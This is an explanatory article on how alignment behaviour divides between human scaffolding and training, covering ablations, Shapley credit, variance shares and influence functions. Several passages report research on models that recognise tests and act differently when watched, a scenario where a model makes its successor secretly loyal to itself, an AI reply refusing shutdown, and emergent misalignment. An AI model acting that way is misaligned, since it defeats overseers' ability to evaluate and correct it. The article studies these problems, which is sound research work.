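# How much of a model's apparent alignment comes from human scaffolding rather than training

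## What human inputs shape a model's behaviour, and where does each one act?

A large language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Researchers call a model aligned when its behaviour fits the goals, norms and values of the people it serves.

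Aligned behaviour depends heavily on people, who write much of the text a model learns from, show it good answers, rank its attempts, give it standing instructions and correct it in conversation. Human scaffolding is everything people supply that makes a model behave well, whether during training or while the model runs. How much an input contributed to the behaviour may differ from the effect of removing it. For example, if either of two inputs would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, even though the model learned from both.

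Engineers also use the word "scaffold" for the program that runs a model as an agent, for example to edit files or browse the web. This program, also called a harness, passes the model instructions, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. It is not human scaffolding in the sense above. In the safety tests for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gave four models the same 254 malicious tasks, with the same agent software, tools and permission limits. K2-Horizon's largest model fully refused 46.9% of the tasks, while GLM-5.2, another open model, fully refused 62.2%. The harness cannot explain that gap, since it was the same for both. A system prompt that a person wrote does count as human scaffolding, even when a harness delivers it.

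### From raw text to a working assistant

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It runs in stages, each starting with the weights from the previous one.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. Developers train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and the K2 Team used about 22 trillion for four of its six models. The resulting base model can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. People supply the writing, mostly without AI in mind, and developers choose what to keep. Some of the data is now synthetic, including roughly 10 trillion tokens in the K2 data.

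Pretraining text gives a model assumptions and tendencies as well as facts, so alignment work never begins from a blank slate, as Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher, makes a stronger claim in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, that pretraining on human data yields something that understands human values "fairly innately". But a model can understand a value without acting on it, and the same text includes many stories about AI systems that turn on their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it as a particular character, such as an AI assistant.

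Midtraining continues the same prediction task on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of documents. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens, and the largest K2 model used about 1.9 trillion. To prepare the model for later stages, Ettinger and colleagues mixed in instructions and worked reasoning, and the K2 Team added records of agents at work. Some researchers also add documents meant to shape values, a practice that *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines. People contribute at this stage largely by selecting and designing the data.

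Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Sencar and colleagues relied mainly on people to produce these examples. Seven scholars of Islamic ethics, law and related fields spent about a year probing existing models for answers that departed from a chosen ethical framework, then wrote, edited or approved better ones. They produced 2,782 examples, about a fifth of them taken word for word from a model. The K2 Team instead used two AI models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, to generate most of its SFT data, and training on these data ran to 330 billion tokens for its largest model.

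The standard method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt, and people rank them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. They then train the fine-tuned model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes these steps, lists AI judges as an alternative source of preferences that scales well but may pass on the judge's biases.

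Developers use preference judgments from both people and models. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that it uses crowd workers to choose between responses and to test the models for safety. The Olmo 3 team was able to do without human rankings. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model writes better answers. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more came from multi-turn conversations.

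Many developers now skip preference training for reasoning and agent work, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, and go straight to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The K2 Team's version works like this. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, and a verifier gives each attempt *i* a score *r*ᵢ. The training signal for that attempt is its advantage,

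*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores,

and the update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. When all attempts in a group get the same score, the team discards the group, because it contains nothing to learn from. This is why *What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source": it cannot reward an attempt that the model never makes.

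Here people supply the task and the scoring rule, and the rule can include a fair amount of ethics. To teach its model to admit ignorance, the K2 Team gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for abstaining on a question that has an answer. On questions where the model ought to abstain, abstaining earned 1 and any answer earned 0. On an answerable question, guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining once the chance of being right exceeds one in four. Once someone had chosen that threshold, software and AI judges could apply the rule to thousands of prompts without any person reading a response.

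Developers also decide when to stop training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how they typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. The K2 Team, for instance, evaluated its model after reinforcement learning, looked for weaknesses and targeted them in the final round of SFT. A person's judgement that something is a weakness may not appear in any dataset, so it is easy to overlook.

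After training, the weights stay fixed, but people keep supplying text. The operator, the company or developer that builds a product on the model, writes a system prompt that comes before the conversation and gives standing instructions about tone, limits and safety. Users add requests, documents and corrections. These runtime inputs make up much of the context, which is the text available to the model when it responds. They can change behaviour a great deal, but they don't carry over to a new conversation unless somebody supplies them again.

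### Who supplies an input, and where it sits

The stages above differ in who supplies the input and in whether it ends up in the weights or stays in the context. The phrase "human scaffolding rather than training" suggests a single choice and so obscures these two distinctions. Web pages and crowd workers' rankings are human inputs, but they reach the model through training. An error message reaches the model at runtime, but no person writes it in response to the model.

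| Supplier | In the weights | In the context |
|---|---|---|
| People | Human-written web pages; the experts' demonstrations in Sencar and colleagues; crowd workers' preference choices | An operator's system prompt; a user's correction |
| AI systems | Synthetic pretraining text; most of *K2-Horizon*'s SFT data; Olmo 3's model-made preference pairs | A second model's criticism of a draft; a coordinating agent's instructions to its helpers |
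| An automatic check | Reward from running the model's code or counting the formatting rules it met | An error message or failed test that an agent reads during a task |

The rows are less distinct than they look. Tice and colleagues used AI models to write nearly 15 million synthetic documents about how AI systems behave, but the researchers decided what the documents should depict. Similarly, an AI judge may apply a rubric that a person wrote. It helps to ask both who produced the text or score and who decided what it should depict or reward, because people often still make that decision when AI does the producing.

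Developers can also correct a behaviour through the context first and through training later. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two releases of one model with identical weights, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier Claude models did. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer site, and planned to address it in training for future releases. If that training worked, the improvement would come from the later models' weights instead of the system prompt.

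### Apparent alignment

Apparent alignment is good behaviour observed under given conditions, and it may not hold under others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successor, Claude Fable 5.1, gives an unusually direct example because the company tested the same weights both through its programming interface (API) with no system prompt and on claude.ai with a near-final version of the production prompt. Neither test included the product's additional safeguards, such as real-time monitoring.

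| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Appropriate handling of multi-turn self-harm conversations | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Appropriate handling of multi-turn child-safety conversations | 84% (± 6) | 100% |

On single requests, the failure rate fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the failing responses discouraged drug use but gave too much procedural detail. In the self-harm tests, a user of claude.ai would see a model that nearly always responds well, while a developer who called the same model without instructions would see it fall short in four conversations out of ten. Two tests of the June weights gave 54% and 58%, and the new weights gave 60%, all with margins of 14 points, which suggests that the training fix had not yet had a measurable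 effect.

The conditions a model works under can change even when no human input is withdrawn. In chat, the largest K2 model scored 0.976 out of 1 on refusing general harmful requests. Working as an agent, it fully refused 58.2% of direct malicious requests, and only 30% of those that involved harmful operations on files. The two suites use different tasks, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, the K2 Team concludes that the model recognises the vocabulary of an attack better than it recognises a harmful action. A chat test would have shown little sign of this weakness.

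*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes this point formally. Any test covers a finite set of interactions. If two models behave identically in all of them but differently elsewhere, they produce the same distribution of test results, so no score computed from those results can tell them apart. The problem gets worse if a model's behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested. Such a model looks compliant within the test whether it is merely fragile, having learned habits that fit the test format, or strategic, pursuing different objectives when it detects a test.

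This result concerns what tests can prove, and it leaves open whether real models diverge. Tests still find failures and put bounds on behaviour in the situations they cover. Evidence from inside the model can narrow the possibilities further. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, but that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. So one condition for divergence is present, but the divergence itself looks small for now.

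Asking a model about its motives also doesn't establish what drives its behaviour. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, models learned a motivation from midtraining documents and then went through further training. When that training used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, the models relied on the motivation much less but still stated it when asked.

### Three ways to take people away

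"What if people stopped helping?" can mean at least three experiments, and a result from one does not carry over to the others.

The easiest test is to remove a runtime input from a finished model. The weights stay the same, and anyone can put the input back. Anthropic's comparison of claude.ai with the bare API comes close to this, although the two may differ in more than the prompt. Such a test shows how the model behaves today without that input, but not where its remaining good behaviour came from.

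A second experiment removes data from a training run and trains the model again. Tice and colleagues did this with text about AI. They removed the 9.3% of pretraining documents and 7.9% of midtraining documents that a blocklist flagged, replaced them with other documents, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model, using about 20,000 GPU-hours. Given scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option, the base model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the one trained on filtered text 31%. The removed text was mostly written by people, so not all human contributions push a model towards good behaviour.

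The most drastic way to withdraw human input would be to remove people from all later training. Nobody would write new demonstrations, rank answers, set scoring rules or read the test results, and each model would train on what earlier models produced. The models would keep what they had learned from human text, at least at first, but nobody would be there to notice faults and repair them. *K2-Horizon* describes a partial version of this, in which AI models wrote the demonstrations, played the users and judged much of the work, but a human team still designed the pipelines and decided what needed fixing.

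This last case could come about without anyone planning it, if researchers hand over one task after another until AI systems do most AI research. That has not happened yet. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model remained well below its human researchers and engineers. One of the test scenarios in Tice and colleagues is a small version of the problem. The model has to design its successor, and can either make it adopt the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own while appearing to comply. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman. People can still check much of what today's models do, and the good behaviour recorded so far comes from models that had those checks.

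## How can credit for a behaviour be divided among several inputs?

In an ablation, researchers remove one input, rerun or retrain the model, and measure what changes. When a model has several inputs, the result can depend on which of the others are present. A factorial design accounts for this by testing all 2ⁿ combinations of *n* inputs, with each input either on or off.

Suppose a developer uses two safety inputs, safety training and a system prompt with safety instructions. The developer measures the misaligned rate, the share of test scenarios in which the model picks a harmful option.

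| Misaligned rate (invented) | No safety prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 50% | 30% |
| Safety training | 20% | 10% |

Together the two inputs cut the rate by 40 percentage points, but training's share of the credit depends on which input is counted first. If training is counted first, it lowers the rate from 50% to 20% and is credited with 30 points, which leaves 10 for the prompt. If the prompt is counted first, each input is credited with 20 points. Both accounts are correct. The prompt would have helped an untrained model too, so the fact that developers train a model before anyone writes a prompt for it doesn't settle how to divide the credit.

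The accounts differ because the inputs interact, so the effect of each depends on whether the other is present. If their separate effects of 30 and 20 points added up, the two together would reduce the failure rate from 50% to zero. The rate falls only to 10%, presumably because either input alone would have fixed some of the scenarios. Whether the inputs seem to overlap also depends on the scale. The prompt lowers the failure rate from 50% to 30% in the untrained model and from 20% to 10% in the trained one, so its effect after training is smaller in percentage points but larger as a proportion of failures removed (half rather than 40%).

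*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of overlap. The study tested 13 models on 450 scenarios about US policy, varying whether the prompt included a political identity label for the user and whether the user stated an opinion. AI judges scored each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right). With both signals present, the average shift ranged from 3.8 to 7.1 across models, while adding up the separate shifts would have given 6.6 to 10.5. The result held whether or not the opinion fitted the identity, so opposing signals cancelling out can't fully explain it. The judges agreed less with one another when both signals were present, which makes the exact sizes uncertain.

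### Averaging over every order

One way to avoid choosing an order is to use them all. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this method in 1951 for sharing out the gains of a group whose members cooperate. List every order in which the members could join, note how much the total rises each time a given member joins, and take the average. For *N* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = (1/*N*!) × Σ [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)],

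where the sum runs over all *N*! orders, *S* is the set of inputs that come before *i* in that order, and *v*(*S*) is the improvement when only the inputs in *S* are on. In the invented example, *v* is 30 for training alone, 20 for the prompt alone and 40 for both. There are two orders, so

training: (30 + 20) / 2 = 25 points,

prompt: (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points.

These add up to the full 40. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list three conditions that single out this way of dividing the total. Inputs that always contribute equally get equal credit, an input that never changes anything gets none, and if two outcomes are added together, each input's credits for them are added too. The last condition is a stronger assumption than it looks, and game theorists have described it as mathematically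 convenient. Someone who drops it can divide the 40 points differently without making a mistake.

The values also depend on what counts as one input, a problem that Kumar and colleagues demonstrate with duplicated data. Suppose the safety prompt has two paragraphs that give the same instructions in different words, so that either alone would have the full effect. If the developer counts the paragraphs as separate inputs, there are six orders to average over. Training's credit falls from 25 points to 23.3, and the prompt's rises from 15 to 16.7, or 8.3 per paragraph, although the model hasn't changed. Anyone dividing credit among kinds of human scaffolding has to make similar choices, such as whether to count demonstrations and preference labels as one input or two.

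### Credit is a poor guide to what survives

If the operator in the example deletes the safety prompt, the misaligned rate rises from 10% to 20%, the table's figure for training without the prompt. Adding the prompt's 15 points of credit to the original 10% would wrongly predict 25%. Kumar and colleagues observe that the effect of changing one input is only one of the terms that go into its Shapley value.

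In other cases the gap is much wider. The table below adds two more invented ones.

| Invented case | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both | Credit: training / prompt | Rate if the prompt goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial overlap | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 25 / 15 | 20% |
| Redundant | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20 / 20 | 10% |
| Each needs the other | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 20 / 20 | 50% |

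In the redundant case, a researcher who removed the inputs one at a time might conclude that neither has any effect, even though removing both returns the rate to 50%. The last row could describe a model whose training taught it to follow safety instructions but gave it no caution of its own, so neither the training nor the prompt has any effect without the other. Each input gets 20 points of credit in both cases, but removing only the prompt leaves the rate unchanged in the redundant case and eliminates the entire benefit in the last row.

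Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They study methods that divide a model's output among the features of its input, such as the pixels of an X-ray or a loan applicant's credit score. Shapley-based methods belong to a family in which the shares add up to the total and, where features don't interact, each gets the credit it would get alone. They show that, for any reasonably flexible class of models, shares from methods in this family can be no better than random guessing for working out what happens when a feature changes. Changing the feature and running the model again can do better. The theorem covers worst cases, and it concerns features rather than training stages, so it doesn't show that credit shares always mislead. But the same problem arises with just two inputs in the redundant and mutually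 dependent cases.

To find out which behaviour would survive if people stopped supplying certain inputs, researchers need to test the model without those inputs. If people might stop supplying several at once, the test needs to remove all of them together, because removing each input on its own doesn't show what happens when they are all missing.

### Shares of variance

Many studies report a percentage of variance instead of points of credit. They run several models under several prompts, measure how widely the scores spread around their overall average, and calculate how much of that spread goes with each factor. The usual measure is eta-squared,

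*η*² = (sum of squares for the factor) / (total sum of squares).

The total sum of squares adds up the squared distance of every score from the overall average. The factor's sum of squares does the same after replacing each score with the average for its group, such as all scores under the same prompt.

The choice of prompts strongly affects the result. In the invented figures below, a developer tests the same two models once with two mildly different prompts and once with two extreme ones.

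| Misaligned rate (invented) | Mild: careful wording | Mild: relaxed wording | Extreme: strict safety rules | Extreme: urged to cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18% | 22% | 0% | 40% |
| Model B | 28% | 32% | 10% | 50% |

The overall average is 25% in both tests, and model B is always 10 points worse than model A. With the mild prompts, the sum of squares is 16 for prompts and 100 for models, so prompts explain 14% of the variance and models 86%. With the extreme prompts, the sums are 1,600 and 100, so prompts explain 94% and models 6%, even though the difference between the models is still 10 points. Squaring exaggerates the swing, because the gap between prompts grew tenfold but its sum of squares grew a hundredfold.

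Two audits of political stance reached opposite results because they varied the prompt by different amounts. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave seven models political questionnaires with ten rewordings of the same request. Model identity explained 90% to 98% of the variance, and wording less than 2%. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, instead put ideological personas in the system prompt. The prompt then explained 88% and 93% of the variance on two scales, and model identity less than 3%. They attribute this split partly to having chosen personas that span the political range. Both results can be right, but neither measures how much of a model's stance comes from the prompt in general.

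The share depends on which outcome is measured, too. When Fu and colleagues assigned political personas to five models, the persona explained 11% to 25% of the variance in where an answer fell on the scale, but at most 1.3% of the variance in how far a user's identity or opinion moved it. Eta-squared also has no sign, so a prompt that makes a model worse adds as much variance as one that makes it better by the same amount. An input with a large share therefore doesn't necessarily deserve credit for good behaviour.

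The order in which factors enter the analysis can matter here too, if they don't occur in every combination. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) analyses simulations in which language models act out personas and comment on posts. In runs with two models drawn from a pool of five, the choice of model added 10.4 percentage points to the explained variance in comments per post when it entered straight after persona, but only 6.0 points when it entered after both persona and the particular run. The models present varied from run to run, so model and run partly overlapped. When all four models in a smaller pool took part in every run, the figures were 30.8 and 30.5, so the order hardly mattered.

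### Why real experiments fall short of the full table

Runtime inputs are easy to switch on and off, but each combination of training inputs needs its own trained model. Testing every combination of five training inputs would take 32 training runs. Tice and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 GPU-hours for a fairly small model, so 32 such runs would take about 640,000 GPU-hours, without repeating any. Researchers can test a selected fraction of the combinations instead, but then they can't separate some effects from others.

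They can also estimate the missing cells. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) do this for whole training stages. Their method records how each update changed the weights, uses a linear approximation to carry that change through all later updates, and calculates its effect on the final model's behaviour. Adding up these effects for every update in a stage gives an estimate of what would be different if the stage had never happened. When they compared the estimates with models retrained without the stage, the estimates correlated with the real effects at 0.86 to 0.98 for a language model classifying toxic comments and at 0.55 to 0.84 for an image classifier.

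This is encouraging for small systems, and influence functions apply a similar approximation to single training examples. But the possible error grows exponentially with the number of remaining updates, so early stages such as pretraining are the hardest to assess. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method can work on large models. The method also adds separate effects together, so it can't represent redundancy, where removing two inputs together does far more damage than the sum of removing each alone.

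Random variation is another obstacle. If the developer in the first example used 100 scenarios per cell, the standard error would be 4 points for the 20% rate and 3 points for the 10% rate. The 10-point difference would have a 95% margin of error of almost 10 points either way. The 10-point overlap is harder to detect because it combines the errors of all four cells, which gives it a margin of more than 16 points. More scenarios would narrow these margins, but retraining also adds variation from random starting weights and the order of the data, which the developer can measure only by repeating the training.

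Tice and colleagues added documents about AI behaviour at different points in training. In base models, the later additions changed the misaligned rate most. The pattern was less clear after post-training. Models that saw extra documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining were misaligned in 13.2% of cases, compared with 15.2% for models that saw them only in the final 1% of training. That difference of two percentage points might reflect the timing or chance variation between runs.

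When researchers remove training data, they can train on less text or fill the gap with other documents. Either choice may affect behaviour, so the comparison is between two training mixtures. Prompts have a milder version of the problem. Fu and colleagues put identity labels in the system prompt and opinions in the user's message, so position could have explained some of the difference. They moved each signal to the other position in two models, and both signals still had an effect. Such a control is easy to run for a prompt, but for training data it requires another training run. An ablation also holds everything else fixed, which may not be realistic. A developer who could no longer get preference labels would probably improve the demonstrations to compensate, so the real damage would be smaller than the ablation suggests.

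Finally, a model that recognises tests can distort the measured rates and the credit computed from them. Suppose the four rates in the first example are the true ones in ordinary use, but safety training also makes the model recognise half of the test scenarios, and it always behaves well in those. The trained model's measured rates would be half their true values, 10% without the prompt and 5% with it. Training's credit would rise from 25 points to 32.5, and the prompt's would fall from 15 to 12.5. If the developer then dropped the prompt, they would expect a misaligned rate of 10%, but the rate in ordinary use would be 20%.

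## Can influence functions find the training data behind an aligned behaviour?

An influence function uses the finished model's gradients to estimate how much a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model once for every example, and few developers have the compute to do that even for a small dataset.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give a short derivation. Training looks for the parameters *θ* (the model's weights) that minimise the average loss over *N* examples,

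*J*(*θ*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *L*(*z*ⱼ, *θ*),

where *L*(*z*ⱼ, *θ*) measures how badly the model predicts example *z*ⱼ. Now give one example, *z*ᵢ, a small extra weight *ε*, so that training minimises *J*(*θ*) + *ε* × *L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*). The best parameters depend on *ε*, so write them as *θ*(*ε*). The slope at a minimum is zero, which means that for every *ε*

∇*J*(*θ*(*ε*)) + *ε* × ∇*L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*(*ε*)) = 0.

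Here ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. Differentiating this equation with respect to *ε* and then setting *ε* to zero gives

*H* × d*θ*/d*ε* + ∇*L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*) = 0, so d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*).

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The same push moves the parameters a long way where the loss is nearly flat and only a little where it curves steeply. The last step is the chain rule. If *f* is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a refusal, then

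influence of *z*ᵢ on *f* = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*).

A positive score means that giving the example more weight would increase *f*. Removing the example takes away its weight of 1/*N*, so the predicted change in *f* is the score times −1/*N*.

A model with one parameter shows how accurate the prediction is. Suppose the data are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the loss on each number *x* is (*θ* − *x*)²/2, and the behaviour of interest is the fitted value of *θ*. The best fit is the mean, 0.25. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the last number is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so that number's influence is 0.75. The predicted change in the fit from removing it is −0.75/4 = −0.1875. The actual change is −0.25, because the mean of the remaining numbers is 0.

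The estimate falls short because removing the 1 also removes its share of the curvature. The Hessian drops from 1 to 0.75, and dividing −0.1875 by 0.75 gives exactly −0.25. With 999 zeros and a single 1, the estimate would be off by only 0.1%. The error in this model depends on the share of the data removed, so deleting a quarter of a huge dataset at once would again make the estimate 25% too small.

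### From one parameter to billions

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, but neither is true of a language model. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the disagreement between influence estimates and real retraining into five parts. Two are approximation errors, from treating a curve as a straight line and from inverting the Hessian inexactly. For most of the networks tested, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the rest.

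The other three parts arise because retraining and influence functions measure different things. Retraining usually begins from fresh random weights, while the formula describes a small move away from the final ones. Practitioners add a constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it, which also keeps the new weights close to the old. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so a retrained model may differ just because it trained for longer.

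Influence scores approximate a quantity that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the finished model would change if it had to unlearn one example while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents this as a classical way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions. This is a narrower question than the one people usually have in mind, because it doesn't cover how the model would have developed if trained without the example, or whether it would have learned the same thing from other text.

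Even this narrower quantity is expensive. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Researchers get around this with EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It treats each layer separately and ignores the interactions between layers. A layer multiplies its input activations *a* by a weight matrix *W*, and the gradient for *W* is the product of *a* and *δ*, the gradient at the layer's output. EK-FAC assumes that the statistics of the two factorise, so that two small matrices can stand in for the layer's curvature:

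*H*_W ≈ *A* ⊗ *S*, where *A* is the average of *aa*ᵀ and *S* is the average of *δδ*ᵀ.

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole other matrix. The product can be inverted by inverting just *A* and *S*. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while *A* and *S* have a million each. The factorisation gets the amount of curvature partly wrong, so the eigenvalue correction keeps the directions from *A* and *S* and remeasures the curvature along each one using the training gradients.

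In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to study large language models with influence functions for the first time. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, while the previous record was an image model with 300 million. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, they included a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and a story about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

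These passages suggest that the larger model drew on the idea of wanting to survive. But Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the proximal Bregman response function, not against a model retrained without the stories. They also searched only part of the training text, and they analysed pretrained models, although the assistant had been fine-tuned. Influence was spread over many passages, an early hint that removing a few documents might have little effect.

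They also left out the attention layers, but this probably matters less. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that in a small language model, attention accounted for 25% of the parameters analysed but only 14.5% of the influence.

### Asking about a trait instead of a sentence

When the query is a specific sentence, like the shutdown reply, the highest-scoring examples often resemble its wording more than its meaning. This makes it hard to study a trait such as honesty, which a model can show in many ways. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the formula but changes *f* from the probability of a sentence to the model's activation along a concept vector, a direction in its internal activations associated with the trait.

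They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. Each training set was half harmful and half benign. Removing the top-scoring examples and retraining reduced the trait in every case, and Concept Influence did this better than ordinary influence functions. A much faster method measures how strongly each example activates the concept vector, without computing gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples when they were flawed solutions to maths problems.

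Kowal and colleagues also tried real data, using assistant conversations that volunteers wrote for the OpenAssistant project. Training a base model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its score for "evil" responses from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the low-compute method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The developers could therefore have reached that instruction-following score without the other 95% of the human-written conversations, which may have taught the model the same things as the 5%.

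Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) applied a related idea to refusal in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. They chose 75 features from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and fitted a regression that uses them to predict how likely the model is to start its reply with "I can't". Then they took one training step on a single example and calculated how the regression's coefficients would shift. An example can shift them by changing how the model represents a prompt or how readily it refuses.

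Many of the 200 examples analysed affected features they weren't meant to, and retraining without the worst of them improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. The analysis is therefore useful for cleaning a dataset, but it gives a rather rough account of why the model refuses. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the regression predicted whether the model would refuse with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68%.

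### Removing the examples and retraining

In July 2026 Rosser and Lee published a more direct test, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They gave the midtrained version of OLMo-3 7B a short round of SFT on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the reasoning data its developers had used. They trained a LoRA adapter, a set of small extra matrices, and left the original weights fixed.

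They picked seven behaviours that were stronger after this training: using bold text and structured formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting an alternative. For each behaviour, an AI model graded the answers to 100 questions.

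Rosser and Lee then ranked all 25,000 examples by their likely contribution to each behaviour. Besides EK-FAC, they tried ranking with a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's activations), a comparison of how SFT had shifted the activations, and an AI judge that read every example. They removed the top 10%, and in a second round the top 25%, retrained the adapter, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random.

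Refusal was the only behaviour Rosser and Lee could clearly filter out. For most other behaviours, no method did better than removing examples at random. A probe for ethical frameworks seemed to work, but the model from that run had barely become an assistant and scored like the midtrained model on everything else. The result for feelings is especially odd. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", and they removed fifty times that many, but the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. They also deleted the asterisks that mark bold text from the whole training set, but the share of answers with bold text didn't fall.

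Rosser and Lee then trained on coding problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and presenting both sides. Bold text and the validation of feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase. When they added to the coding data the examples that the judge and the probe had ranked highest for refusal, refusal came back. For this one behaviour, removing the examples and adding them back gave consistent results.

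The methods may have been bad at finding the right examples. To check, Rosser and Lee ran a positive control, a test with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then removed 6,000 examples.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned rate after retraining |
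|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge and the probe passed this test easily, so their failures in the main experiment are evidence about the data. EK-FAC barely beat random removal even on this test, so its failure in the main experiment is better evidence about EK-FAC than about the data. EK-FAC found more of the risky examples than the activation comparison did, but removing the examples it picked left twice as much misalignment, presumably because some risky examples do more harm than others.

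The control was also easier than the main experiment. The harmful examples made up half the data and all dealt with one recognisable subject. Each method could also remove half the dataset, compared with at most a quarter in the main experiment. A method can pass this control and still miss a source that is weak or doesn't resemble the behaviour it produces.

### Rewriting the same examples

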